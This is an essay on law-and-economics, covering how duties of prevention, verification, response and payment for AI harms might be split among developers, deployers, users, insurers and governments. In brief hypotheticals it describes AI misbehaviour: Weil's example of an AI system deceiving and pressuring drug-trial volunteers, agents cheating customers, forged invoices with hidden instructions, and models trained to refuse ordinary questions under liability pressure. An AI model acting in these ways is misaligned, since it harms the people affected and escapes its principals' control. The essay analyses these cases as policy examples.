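# Which AI risks belong to developers and which belong to states

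## What is being assigned, and to whom

AI systems sometimes harm people, and might one day harm a great many at once. Which company, person or government must deal with this is a question for law, economics and public policy. General-purpose AI models, which can write text, produce software and carry out tasks on a computer, have made the question harder to answer. One company trains such a model, many others build products on it, and the people who use those products may never learn whose model they are using.

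Assigning responsibility for a risk means assigning four duties: preventing the harm, verifying that the prevention works, responding when it fails, and paying for the damage. One party could do all of this, but in most dangerous industries several parties divide the duties.

In air travel, the manufacturer designs the aircraft and the airline maintains it and trains the pilots, so they share the work of prevention. A government regulator checks the design before the aircraft may carry passengers. If it crashes, fire crews and hospitals respond first, followed by investigators, who in the United States come from the National Transportation Safety Board. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) traces much of the improvement in airline safety to public accident records like the Board's. The airline, the manufacturer and their insurers pay for the losses. The passengers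 have the most to lose and do almost none of this work. A law that made the manufacturer pay for every crash would assign only one of the four duties of prevention, checking, response and payment. It would leave open who inspects the factory, for example.

### The parties and what each controls

The developer is the company, such as OpenAI, that trains an AI model and decides whether and how to test, use and release it. It controls the training data, the safeguards inside the model and who gets access. Before anyone outside the company has seen a model, the developer can decide not to release it.

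The deployer, which some writers call the "operator", builds a model into a product or runs it in its own operations. The MIT researcher Neil Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, gives the example of the bank JP Morgan, which uses AI to detect fraud. NIST's *Appendix A*, in which the US standards agency describes the jobs people do around an AI system, places "contextual decisions relating to how the AI system is used" at the deployment stage. The deployer therefore chooses what the system can access, which tasks it gets and whether a person checks its work. A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public is also a deployer. An infrastructure provider, such as Microsoft's cloud service Azure, usually supplies the computers for both developers and deployers.

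Users give the system its task and decide what to do with the result. Insurers have no direct control over the system, but they set the price and conditions of cover and can turn away a company whose precautions look poor. Governments (here including the European Union) have powers the others lack, such as compelling a company to open its records or banning a product. Bystanders did not buy the system, have no control over it and may not know it exists, but it can still hurt them.

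Richards and colleagues looked at 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures, and found that accountability did not reliably follow from knowing who built a system and who ran it. Many incidents in which a large technology company was both developer and deployer drew few formal responses or none. The strongest demand for a response, and for new laws, came after incidents with no known developer or deployer. Most of those involved deepfakes, which are faked images, recordings or videos of real people. The database holds only what journalists chose to report, and just 48 of the incidents had a response on file, so this is weak evidence about AI harms in general. Still, it fits with common sense, because a company with no duty to respond can keep quiet even when the failure was plainly its own.

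### Rules before the harm and liability after it

Governments have two main ways to put a duty on someone. They can set rules that apply before any harm happens, such as requirements to test a product, get a licence or report faults. Or they can use liability, which lets a company go ahead as it likes but makes it pay if something goes wrong.

Liability comes in several forms. Under negligence, a party pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Products liability is the branch of law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products.

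Liability compensates victims, but it can also enforce a duty to prevent damage, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. The government then doesn't have to work out the right precautions itself. This only works if the company expects to lose in court and has enough money to pay. Rules can work without either condition, but they require officials to know in advance which precautions are worth demanding, which is hard when the technology changes every few months.

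AI companies have so far done much of their safety work under neither kind of pressure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts were still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into law. A voluntary plan covers prevention and sometimes verification, but the company can rewrite it.

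### Harms that need different treatment

Who ought to hold each duty depends on the harm, and a few differences between harms matter more than the rest.

One distinction is whether the victim is a customer or a bystander. Customers can compare products, read the contract and take their money elsewhere, so a company that harms them has some reason to stop even without a court. Bystanders lack this leverage. Economists call harm to people outside the decision a negative externality. Many victims fall in between. Richards and colleagues have a separate category, "participant", for people who encounter an AI system while seeking something else, such as a job at a company that screens applications with software. These people deal with the deployer but never chose the AI, so for most purposes they are closer to bystanders.

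It also matters whether the harm was accidental or came from deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues separate malfunctions from malicious use, and put risks that come from wide adoption, such as effects on jobs, in a third group called "systemic" risks. When a criminal uses a model to defraud someone, the criminal is to blame. But the police may never find the criminal, or the criminal may have no money to repay the victim. In those cases, the victim's only protection was the developer's safeguards and the deployer's checks.

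Money can fully or nearly repair some harms, as when a bank refunds a stolen deposit. Courts also award damages for injury and death, which help the family but don't undo the loss. Other harms can't be compensated in practice, either because the damages would be more than any company could pay or because the harm is spread so thinly, as with a decline in trust in elections, that no court could determine what each person is owed.

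Last, risks differ in whether anyone can recover from the harm. If an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself) deletes a company's database, the company can restore a backup, but nobody can recall a virus that has spread. Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control, might last an afternoon or be permanent. After a permanent loss there may be no court to award damages and no one able to respond, so protection has to come entirely from prevention and verification.

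### How 272 experts assigned responsibility

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about responsibility for AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons, see the others' anonymous answers, and may then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. It covered 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, cyberattacks and environmental damage. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one.

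The researchers defined responsibility in three parts. Obligation is how far a party should take the lead in dealing with a risk, capability is how far it has the skills and resources to do so, and causal influence is how far it causes or contributes to the harm. Thompson, a co-author, phrases these as questions: should they address the risk, can they, and can their choices cause or reduce the harm? The experts answered with a single score from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible").

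Developers of general-purpose AI received a median score of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. "Governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies, also scored 4 or 5 on most risks. People who are affected by AI but don't use it mostly scored 2 or 3. The paper is not quite consistent about users and infrastructure providers. Its results section gives users "moderate" responsibility at most, and its discussion calls the responsibility of infrastructure providers comparatively low. But the discussion also describes both groups, and deployers, as bearing moderate to high responsibility across many risks. On either reading, users and infrastructure providers rank below developers and governance actors.

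One expert on the panel disagreed, comparing general-purpose AI to a knife and arguing that if the law blamed the manufacturer for every stabbing, the manufacturer would sell blunt knives and determined attackers would switch to clubs. Governments seem to rate deployers higher than the panel did. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, a survey of laws, standards and policy documents, most of them from governments, shows developers and deployers receiving almost equal attention.

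The vulnerability ratings were very different. Users and affected members of the public had median scores of 4 or 5 on nearly all risks, where 5 is "extremely vulnerable", while infrastructure providers had a 2 on most. Developers typically scored 3 or 4, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to lawsuits, damage to reputation and action by regulators, since the direct harm falls on other people. If that is right, a good part of what a developer stands to lose from its own failures depends on the law and public opinion.

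Saeri and colleagues point out that the same gap exists in aviation, where passengers bear the danger but engineers and regulators have to prevent it. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability close the gap in aviation, but they judge the equivalents for AI to be nascent or absent. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, adds that goodwill is no substitute because a developer that slows down for safety loses ground to competitors, while everyone shares the benefit.

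The experts also estimated how bad each risk could get between 2025 and 2030. One of the 24 risks was AI misalignment, in which a system acts against its designers' or users' goals or values. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment at 9% with "pragmatic" mitigation, meaning cost-effective efforts by companies and governments. That was 8 points lower than if everyone carried on as before, which implies a baseline of about 17%. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against adding such figures across risks, because the categories overlap.

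These numbers are opinions, which Saeri and colleagues call summaries of expert belief. Peter Slattery, another co-author, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that these are "the things that experts think are worth paying attention to now". Saeri and colleagues note that specialists in a danger often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Some of the panel volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than most. Among those who named their type of employer, 4% worked for a frontier AI company and 5% for a government, so the two parties at the top of the list had little influence on their own ranking. The last round closed in November 2025, before the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, which might have raised or lowered the scores.

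The larger difficulty in using the study to divide up duties is that it ranks developers and governments together without separating what each should do. The experts' comments suggest that they had different work in mind for each. Those who named developers tended to say that developers choose a model's design. Those who named governments wrote about passing and enforcing rules, and one argued that only governance actors could efficiently defuse a race between developers. The developers' work looks like prevention and the governments' work looks closer to verification, but a single score for "responsibility" can't show that difference, and nobody asked the panel who should pay. More surveys of this kind would not necessarily help, because Saeri and colleagues think that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, including who should be liable. They also warn that a responsibility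 shared among many can end up held by nobody, and that competition gives developers a motive to press governments for weaker rules, in which case both top-ranked parties would fail together.

Four tests can separate the duties that the panel left combined. Which party could prevent the harm at the lowest cost? Would the threat of liability be enough to make that party careful? Could insurers cover the loss if the harm happened anyway? Does any of the work require powers that only a government has?

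## Finding who creates the cost and who can prevent it most cheaply

The first of the four tests grew out of a simpler idea, that whoever causes a harm should pay for it.

### Making the causer pay

Pigou gave the classic account of externalities in *The Economics of Welfare*. They are the benefits a producer gives outsiders but can't charge for, and the harms he does them but can't be made to compensate. One of Pigou's examples was factory smoke, which damaged buildings and vegetables and left the whole town with bigger bills for laundry, cleaning and lighting. The factory owner paid none of those bills, so he had little reason to spend money on reducing the smoke.

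Pigou proposed that the government tax activities that impose such costs and subsidize activities with unpaid benefits. Britain already taxed petrol and motor cars, for instance, and spent the money on the roads that cars wore out. He also pointed to Britain's National Insurance Act. If a district had an unusually high rate of sickness, the Act could make employers, the local authority or the water company pay the extra expense, but only if someone could show that their neglect had caused the excess sickness.

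With AI, that last step is usually the hard part. A smoking chimney has one owner, but when an AI agent at a bank sends money to a fraudster, the developer, the bank, the employee who gave the instruction and the fraudster all helped cause the loss. The principle that whoever causes a loss should pay for it therefore does little to identify who should pay.

### Why it matters who can bargain

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Ronald Coase (1960) thought that Pigou's followers had misunderstood the problem when they looked for ways to restrain a party that harmed another, because restraining that party harms it too. In one of his cases, a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Silencing the machines would help the doctor but harm the confectioner, and Coase thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

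He also argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the best outcome whatever the law was. Suppose a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, the third steer costs him $3. If he doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, so keeping it means forgoing that money. The steer costs him $3 either way, so he keeps the same number of cattle, and the law only affects which of the two men ends up richer.

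Coase went on to stress that real bargaining has costs. People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When smoke drifts over a whole city, these costs can be so high that nobody bargains. Coase accepted that government regulation might do better in such cases, but he warned that officials make mistakes, face political pressure and have no competitors. He believed economists tended to overrate regulation.

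Only some AI harms involve parties who can bargain with each other. A developer and a deployer already have a contract, so if the law assigns a task to the wrong one, they can reassign it by agreement. A woman whose voice a fraudster will clone next year can't negotiate with the developer of the cloning software, because neither knows she will be the victim. For bystanders like her, the law's initial assignment is likely to remain in place.

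### The cheapest cost avoider

Where bargaining fails, someone has to choose who bears the cost. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) started from the goal of minimizing the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. They concluded that, for accidents and pollution, this goal suggests putting the cost on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, now usually called the cheapest cost avoider.

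They also argued that when nobody is sure who can prevent a harm most cheaply, the cost should go to the party that can most easily get whoever that is to act. For example, if it is unclear whether a developer or its deployers could stop a type of fraud more cheaply, the developer is often a sensible choice, because it has a contract with every deployer and can demand precautions or offer discounts to deployers that take them.

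Sometimes the victim is the one who can prevent the loss most cheaply. A pensioner can easily hang up on a clone of her grandson's voice and call him back, but few people would want the law to leave her with the whole loss if she doesn't. Calabresi and Melamed allowed for this by treating efficiency as one of several reasons for assigning a cost, along with a society's views about who should be richer or poorer.

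### How much care is due

Even the cheapest avoider shouldn't prevent every harm at any price. The usual way to set the limit comes from the American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 a tug's crew accidentally set a barge adrift from a Manhattan pier, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore, and Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

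B < P × L.

When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, P is the drop in probability. Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and $40 million of extra testing would cut the chance to 1%. That drop of one percentage point would save $100 million on average, which is more than the testing costs, so the developer ought to do it. If a further round cost $80 million and cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%, it would save only $50 million on average, and the developer could reasonably stop.

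Now suppose the developer would lose only $500 million in the disaster, because the other $9.5 billion of harm would fall on people it will never have to pay. For the developer, the first round of testing is worth 1% of $500 million, or $5 million. The testing costs $40 million, so the developer skips it. It would test only if it expected to bear more than $4 billion of the damage, which few companies could pay.

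The Hand formula probably demands too little care against rare disasters. Markovits points out in *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence* that the standard version counts the average loss but not how widely the possible losses vary. A certain loss of $100 million and a 1% chance of losing $10 billion have the same average, but most people would pay more to avoid the second.

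### When several parties can take care

Several parties in an AI supply chain can usually each help prevent a harm, although the phrase "cheapest cost avoider" suggests that only one can.

Suppose a software firm (the deployer) sells an AI agent that pays invoices, built on another company's (the developer's) model. Without precautions, forged invoices would cost the businesses that use the agent $8 million a year. The developer could spend $0.9 million training the model to ignore instructions hidden in documents. The deployer could spend $0.6 million capping the payments the agent makes without approval. Users could spend a combined $0.3 million phoning new suppliers before paying them. Each precaution would halve whatever loss remains.

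| Who bears the losses | Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Developer's | $0.9m | $4m | $4.9m |
| Deployer alone | Deployer's | $0.6m | $4m | $4.6m |
| Users alone | Users' | $0.3m | $4m | $4.3m |
| Each party, if it skips its own precaution | All three | $1.8m | $1m | $2.8m |

Users can prevent the loss most cheaply here, but leaving all of it with them costs $1.5 million a year more than having everyone take care. Whichever party bears the whole loss, the other two have no reason to be careful. Splitting the loss into equal thirds doesn't fully solve this. If the deployer and the users are already careful, the developer's training would save another $1 million, but the developer wouldn't spend $0.9 million on it because it would keep only a third of the saving.

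A better approach is to expect each party to take the precautions that are worthwhile given what the others should be doing, and to make it pay if it fails to. Hand did something similar in the barge case when he held that the barge's owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours, even though the tug's crew had set the barge adrift. This does not settle which legal rules would achieve the same for AI.

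Contracts can also assign some of the prevention to whoever can do it most cheaply. A developer that had to pay for every forged invoice could require deployers to cap payments. It would then have to check that thousands of deployers comply, which is the last of the transaction costs Coase lists.

The party that notices a problem may be unable to fix it. Ian Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, notes that some companies, perhaps small businesses, that sell AI services directly to customers lack the power or access to deal with every risk. He argues that they need a way to pass problems back up the chain to whichever supplier is best placed to fix them. Reporting a fault is a very small burden, so under the Hand formula even a deployer that could do nothing else would nearly always have to report one.

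### Does responsibility follow control?

A popular shortcut assigns responsibility to whoever has control, so the developer answers for the model, the deployer for the product and the user for the instructions. This often gives the right result. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a copy of its model to a university, which carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks the university may properly be liable, but that the developer should not be unless it had some reason to expect carelessness. The university controlled the retraining and could have prevented the error most cheaply by testing the result.

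With AI agents, the party that creates the cost and the party that can prevent it most cheaply can be different. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. The user picked the goal and can presumably switch the agent off, but Kolt argues that monitoring may not work well on agents whose decisions people can't interpret and which act at unprecedented speed and scale. The user may be the last to find out if the agent starts cheating customers.

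Kolt instead asks who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to repair it. This is a better test for prevention because it is based on what a party could have done in practice. A developer that chose not to build any monitoring could truthfully say that it had no control over its customers' actions, but not that it had no way to prevent the harm.

The two halves of Kolt's question can have different answers, however. A small deployer may be able to prevent a harm that only a large developer can afford to repair. Making the developer pay would help the victims but give the deployer no reason to be careful, unless the developer could recover the money from the deployer. It therefore seems better to assign the duty of prevention by the first half of the question and the duty of payment by the second.

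### When rivals are in a hurry

In practice, a developer also watches its competitors when deciding whether to test. Suppose the $40 million of testing that would prevent $100 million of expected harm also delays the launch by a month. If every developer waits, testing still costs $40 million. If a rival launches first and takes $90 million of the careful developer's profit, testing costs that developer $130 million, so it would skip the tests even if it had to pay for all $100 million of harm.

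The rival gains the extra $90 million, so it is not a cost to society. Pigou argued similarly that when a new invention takes business from older producers, the lost sales are not a social cost, because buyers gain what those producers lose. A court or regulator using the Hand formula should therefore ignore a developer's complaint that testing would have lost it customers. It should count the harm that haste does to everyone else's safety, since each developer that rushes makes caution more expensive for the others.

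There is little public evidence of this happening. Ramakrishnan cites lawsuits over suicides which allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by one day, and that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. If the plaintiffs are right, making one developer pay for its own harms would not have removed the pressure to launch first. A testing requirement for every developer would remove it, because nobody could gain a lead by skipping the tests.

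### Benefits the developer never collects

Developers also create benefits they aren't paid for. Pigou thought scientific research was the most important example, and general-purpose AI may be another. Suppose a model does $500 million of good and $100 million of harm, and the developer earns $80 million from it. Society is $400 million better off. But if the developer has to pay for all the harm, it loses $20 million and has no reason to release the model.

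This is Ramakrishnan's main objection to making developers pay for every harm regardless of fault, and he applies it to individual answers as well as whole models. For example, people may ask a model about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to hurt themselves, it will train the model to refuse far too often, and people with ordinary questions won't get answers. If it has to pay only when giving the answer was unjustified, its interests are closer to everyone else's. He thinks something similar has probably happened with vaccines, some of which manufacturers stopped making because of liability.

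One reply is that the law should deal with harms and benefits separately. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, and the law professor Gabriel Weil, both quoted by Ramakrishnan, would charge the developer for the harm and have the government subsidise the benefit. This is close to Pigou's pairing of taxes and bounties. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the model handles a particular request. A developer with a large grant would still lose money each time someone misused a piece of code, and would gain if the model refused to write it. Only a subsidy for specific capabilities in specific situations would help, and he doubts that any government could run one.

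That answer is convincing for everyday questions, where no official could work out the value of each reply. It is weaker for tasks like designing a new pathogen, because so few people have a legitimate need to do this that refusing everyone else does little harm. Ramakrishnan accepts that this ability is far more dangerous than sending emails efficiently, but he argues that no clear line separates the two. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is useful to both defenders and attackers.

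In the first test, B should cover the whole burden of a precaution, including the burden on users. Blocking a type of question may hardly burden the developer but burden its users a great deal.

### Hindsight and open weights

The test is much easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Once investigators have traced a theft to a single setting, the deployer who could have changed it at no cost looks like the cheapest avoider. Before the theft, there were hundreds of settings and nobody knew which one mattered. The 2% and 1% probabilities in the example above are invented, and a real developer would have to guess at both.

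This uncertainty can lead parties to take less care, as well as make the verdict unfair. *Least-Cost Avoidance*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, studies accidents that either of two parties could avoid. If neither knows what care would cost the other, they can't tell which of them could avoid the accident more cheaply, so they can't predict whom a court will blame. A developer and a deployer might then each leave the precautions to the other. The remedy is to assign the main precautions in advance, by contract or regulation, even if some might go to the party with slightly higher costs.

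The answer can also change over time, most sharply when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. While the developer keeps them private, it can monitor how people use the model, correct faults and cut off abusers. Ramakrishnan points out that after an open release, the developer can no longer monitor or correct the model, and malicious users can easily remove the safeguards. From then on, only the people who run the copies can take precautions with them.

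Responsibility should follow control at the time of each decision. If it followed only current control, a developer could escape responsibility by giving its model away. Before release, only the developer could prevent all the later misuse, so it should answer for whether releasing the weights was reasonable. What a deployer does with its copy a year later is mainly the deployer's responsibility. The same reasoning covers theft, because a developer that guards its weights badly can lose control of them without deciding to publish them.

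The calculation should include the benefits of openness, such as letting independent researchers study a model's internals. Keeping a model's weights private also prevents less harm when people can download other models with similar abilities. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that Chinese open models would match the hacking abilities of his company's newest model within a year and a half. If Clark is right, withholding a model with those abilities could prevent a good deal of harm in 2026 but very little in 2028.

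## Testing whether liability will make developers careful

The party that could prevent a harm most cheaply may still choose not to. The second test is whether the threat of paying damages would make that party take precautions, or whether a government would have to order them in advance.

### Four conditions that favour liability or rules

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm could pay for all of it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. He concluded that liability should be the main way to control ordinary accidents, while activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct restrictions. A general-purpose AI model doesn't fit neatly into either group, because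 the same model might draft one person's emails and help another design a pathogen.

The best argument for liability is that developers know their models better than anyone else does. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, imagined a regulator who can't tell how dangerous each firm is and has to set one standard for all. The safer firms then spend too much on precautions and the more dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each firm can act on what it knows about its own risk.

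This describes frontier AI fairly well, since most of the leading experts work inside the companies that build the models, as Ramakrishnan observes. In the 2024 AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil argued that liability also requires the government to know less. A court only has to estimate how big a risk was, while officials writing a rule must also know what to do about it.

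However, a developer may know more than the government and still not know enough. Weil conceded that even the leading developers don't know how to build safe systems. A company may also have evidence of a danger and underrate it. Weil's example was Meta, where Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, did not really believe that AI could destroy humanity. Shavell extended his model to firms that underestimate a danger the regulator understands better, and found that rules can then correct their mistake. For example, an intelligence agency might know better than a developer which foreign groups are trying to steal a model's weights.

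Liability is also usually cheaper to administer than inspection, because courts only get involved when someone sues, while inspectors have to visit safe firms as well as dangerous ones. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI, where there are only a handful of companies to inspect and lawsuits against them are expensive. Ramakrishnan notes that victims may struggle to find expert witnesses, because many independent specialists used to work for the developers and probably still own shares in them.

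The remaining questions are whether a developer could pay and whether anyone would manage to sue it, and these matter most for the largest harms.

### A developer that can't pay

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a model that might cause $500 billion of harm, and a $100 million precaution would cut the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $500 million to society (0.1% of $500 billion), five times its cost. But the developer can't lose more than its $20 billion, so the precaution is worth only $20 million to it (0.1% of $20 billion), and it won't spend the $100 million.

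Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. The developer in this example is careless even though the court makes no mistake and the law holds it liable for the full amount, because bankruptcy protects it from paying the last $480 billion.

Shavell's model puts this in a formula. A firm chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

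Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as the firm spends more, and q is the chance that someone sues after an accident. The last factor is the smaller of the harm, h, and the firm's assets, y. The spending that is best for society minimizes x + p(x) × h. The two totals are the same only if a lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay for all the harm.

If the developer also has a 50% chance of not being sued, the precaution is worth only $10 million to it. For the precaution to be worthwhile, the developer would need assets of $100 billion if a lawsuit were certain, and $200 billion if the chance were 50%. The AI division of a very large technology company might pass that threshold, but a start-up would not.

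Once a harm is big enough to bankrupt the developer, a bigger one would cost it nothing more. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a model, one with a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and the other with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. If the developer has to pay however careful it was, it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

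In another of his examples, a developer with $5 billion might cause $200 billion of harm and can choose between three safety programmes. The table adds what each would cost on average if the developer were liable for all the harm.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total expected cost | Society's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4,000m |
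| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

The developer picks the basic programme, although society would be far better off with the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would do better, because a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing. Such a rule could move the developer to the advanced programme, if a court would accept that programme as reasonable care. But on his numbers, no liability rule would get the developer to adopt the comprehensive programme, because it costs $200 million and doing nothing would cost the developer only $100 million on average.

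### Harms that nobody can sue over

AI developers will probably be easier to sue than carbon emitters. Weil pointed out to AXRP that everyone contributes to climate change, so a flood victim would have to sue practically everyone on earth. Harm from AI usually comes from a specific system that a specific company built.

Harm is harder to trace once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer no longer has records of how people use the model. If a hacker runs a downloaded copy, the victims may be unable to show which model he used. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a reason to publish weights, which is the riskier kind of release.

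National borders also complicate liability. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He didn't go ahead, but the case would have raised questions about which country's courts and laws applied. Tran also imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's open models. If the chatbot gives bad advice, patients can probably sue the local company, but Meta's responsibility is unsettled. Even a patient who won against a foreign developer might collect nothing if the developer had no property in the patient's country.

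For some harms, nobody has a legal claim. Weil accepts in *Your AI Breaks It?* that no one could sue over AI-generated election misinformation. Nor could anyone sue a developer for publishing research that helped its rivals catch up, even if the leading companies responded by rushing out dangerous products.

When some victims don't sue, the textbook remedy is to raise the damages in the cases that do reach court. If half the victims sue, each should receive double. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued for this decades ago. It works for small harms, but doubling a $500 billion award against a company with $20 billion gives the company no more reason to be careful, because it can't pay even the original award.

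### Charging for near misses

In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore proposes making developers pay for the risk of such a disaster before one happens, when a smaller accident reveals that they had been running that risk.

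Weil's main example is an AI system that manages a trial of a dangerous new drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The company can afford to compensate a few hundred patients, but it also released a system that manipulates people to reach a goal, and it couldn't have been sure the manipulation would stop at a drug trial. Weil would have the court add punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses, to cover the larger risk.

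Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, which averages out to $500 million. Suppose the model also has a 1% chance of causing a warning accident like the one in the drug trial. For the developer to expect to pay $500 million, the court must award $50 billion ($500 million divided by 1%) when the accident happens.

A developer worth $20 billion can't pay $50 billion either. Its expected bill is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, so it still ignores three-fifths of the risk. Even so, that is a hundred times what it would expect to pay if it were liable only after a catastrophe, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $20 billion costs just $2 million on average.

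How well the scheme works depends mostly on how common warning accidents are. The next table keeps the same catastrophe and the same developer.

| Chance of a warning accident | Warning accidents per catastrophe | Damages needed for each | What the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | $5bn | $500m |
| 2.5% | 250 | $20bn | $500m |
| 1% | 100 | $50bn | $200m |
| 0.1% | 10 | $500bn | $20m |

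Weil draws the same conclusion. He calculates that if there were 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there were only ten, punitive damages probably wouldn't make developers guard against the worst risks. He told AXRP that he doesn't know how often to expect these near misses, and nobody else seems to know either.

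Weil suggests several ways to handle awards that exceed what the developer is worth. Governments could require developers to carry insurance, which would make more money available to pay the award and give a cautious insurer a say in whether to release the model. Victims could also collect from other companies in the supply chain. But in a reply to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil estimated that this would raise the largest collectable sum less than tenfold. If warning accidents turn out to be rare, he would consider having a regulator approve models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, so even he might end up relying on rules for the risks that worry people most.

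### Whether courts could do it

American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court limits their size relative to the victim's actual loss. No court has based them on harm that never occurred. Weil thinks judges could change these doctrines but probably won't, given that they never adopted Polinsky and Shavell's much simpler idea. He would rather have legislatures do it, and explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* that this would also be faster. Courts can't announce a policy in advance, and developers might make their most dangerous decisions before the first cases finish.

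Juries would have to estimate a risk of something like 1 in 10,000 after hearing experts contradict each other. Weil isn't very worried about this. He thinks rough guesses are good enough if they aren't biased in one direction, because a developer deciding whether to release a model cares about the average award. This is right for a company that can pay any award, but not for one that can't pay the larger ones. If the correct award is $20 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $5 billion or $35 billion, the average is correct. But a developer with $20 billion would pay either $5 billion or $20 billion, an average of $12.5 billion.

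A developer might also prevent the warning accidents without making the catastrophe any less likely. For example, it could train its model to be honest with drug-trial volunteers and change nothing else. Weil admits this could happen. Under his formula, damages would be higher when the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk, so developers would gain most from fixing the underlying problem. Someone would still have to work out which precautions do both.

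Taxing developers in advance would avoid the problem of bankruptcy. A company worth $20 billion can't pay $50 billion after an accident, but it could pay $500 million before releasing the model. Weil supports such taxes on carbon, where every tonne does the same damage. He rejects them for AI because no one can measure a model's danger before release, and a tax on model size would charge careful and careless developers the same. He adds that if a government could measure the danger well enough to tax it, the government could simply decide whether to allow the release.

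### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan thinks liability can make some risks worse. A developer that tests its model for a danger creates evidence that the model can cause harm, which victims can use to win their case, and evidence that the company knew, which they can use to ask for punitive damages. The tests might also help the developer prove that it took care, but its lawyers could reasonably conclude that not running them is safer.

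Manufacturers of chemicals and cars face the same temptation, but regulators can order them to test their products and report faults. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for frontier AI in the United States, although California and New York now require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He finds the problem especially troubling for AI because society depends on developers to discover the risks.

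Weil's scheme could strengthen this temptation. He would base the award on how large a risk the developer should have seen when it released the model. An internal study that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would be the plaintiff's best evidence. Without the study, the developer's experts could tell the jury that the chance had looked more like 1 in 10 million. In principle, a court can punish a company over a risk it should have known about, but that is hard to prove when nobody has investigated the risk.

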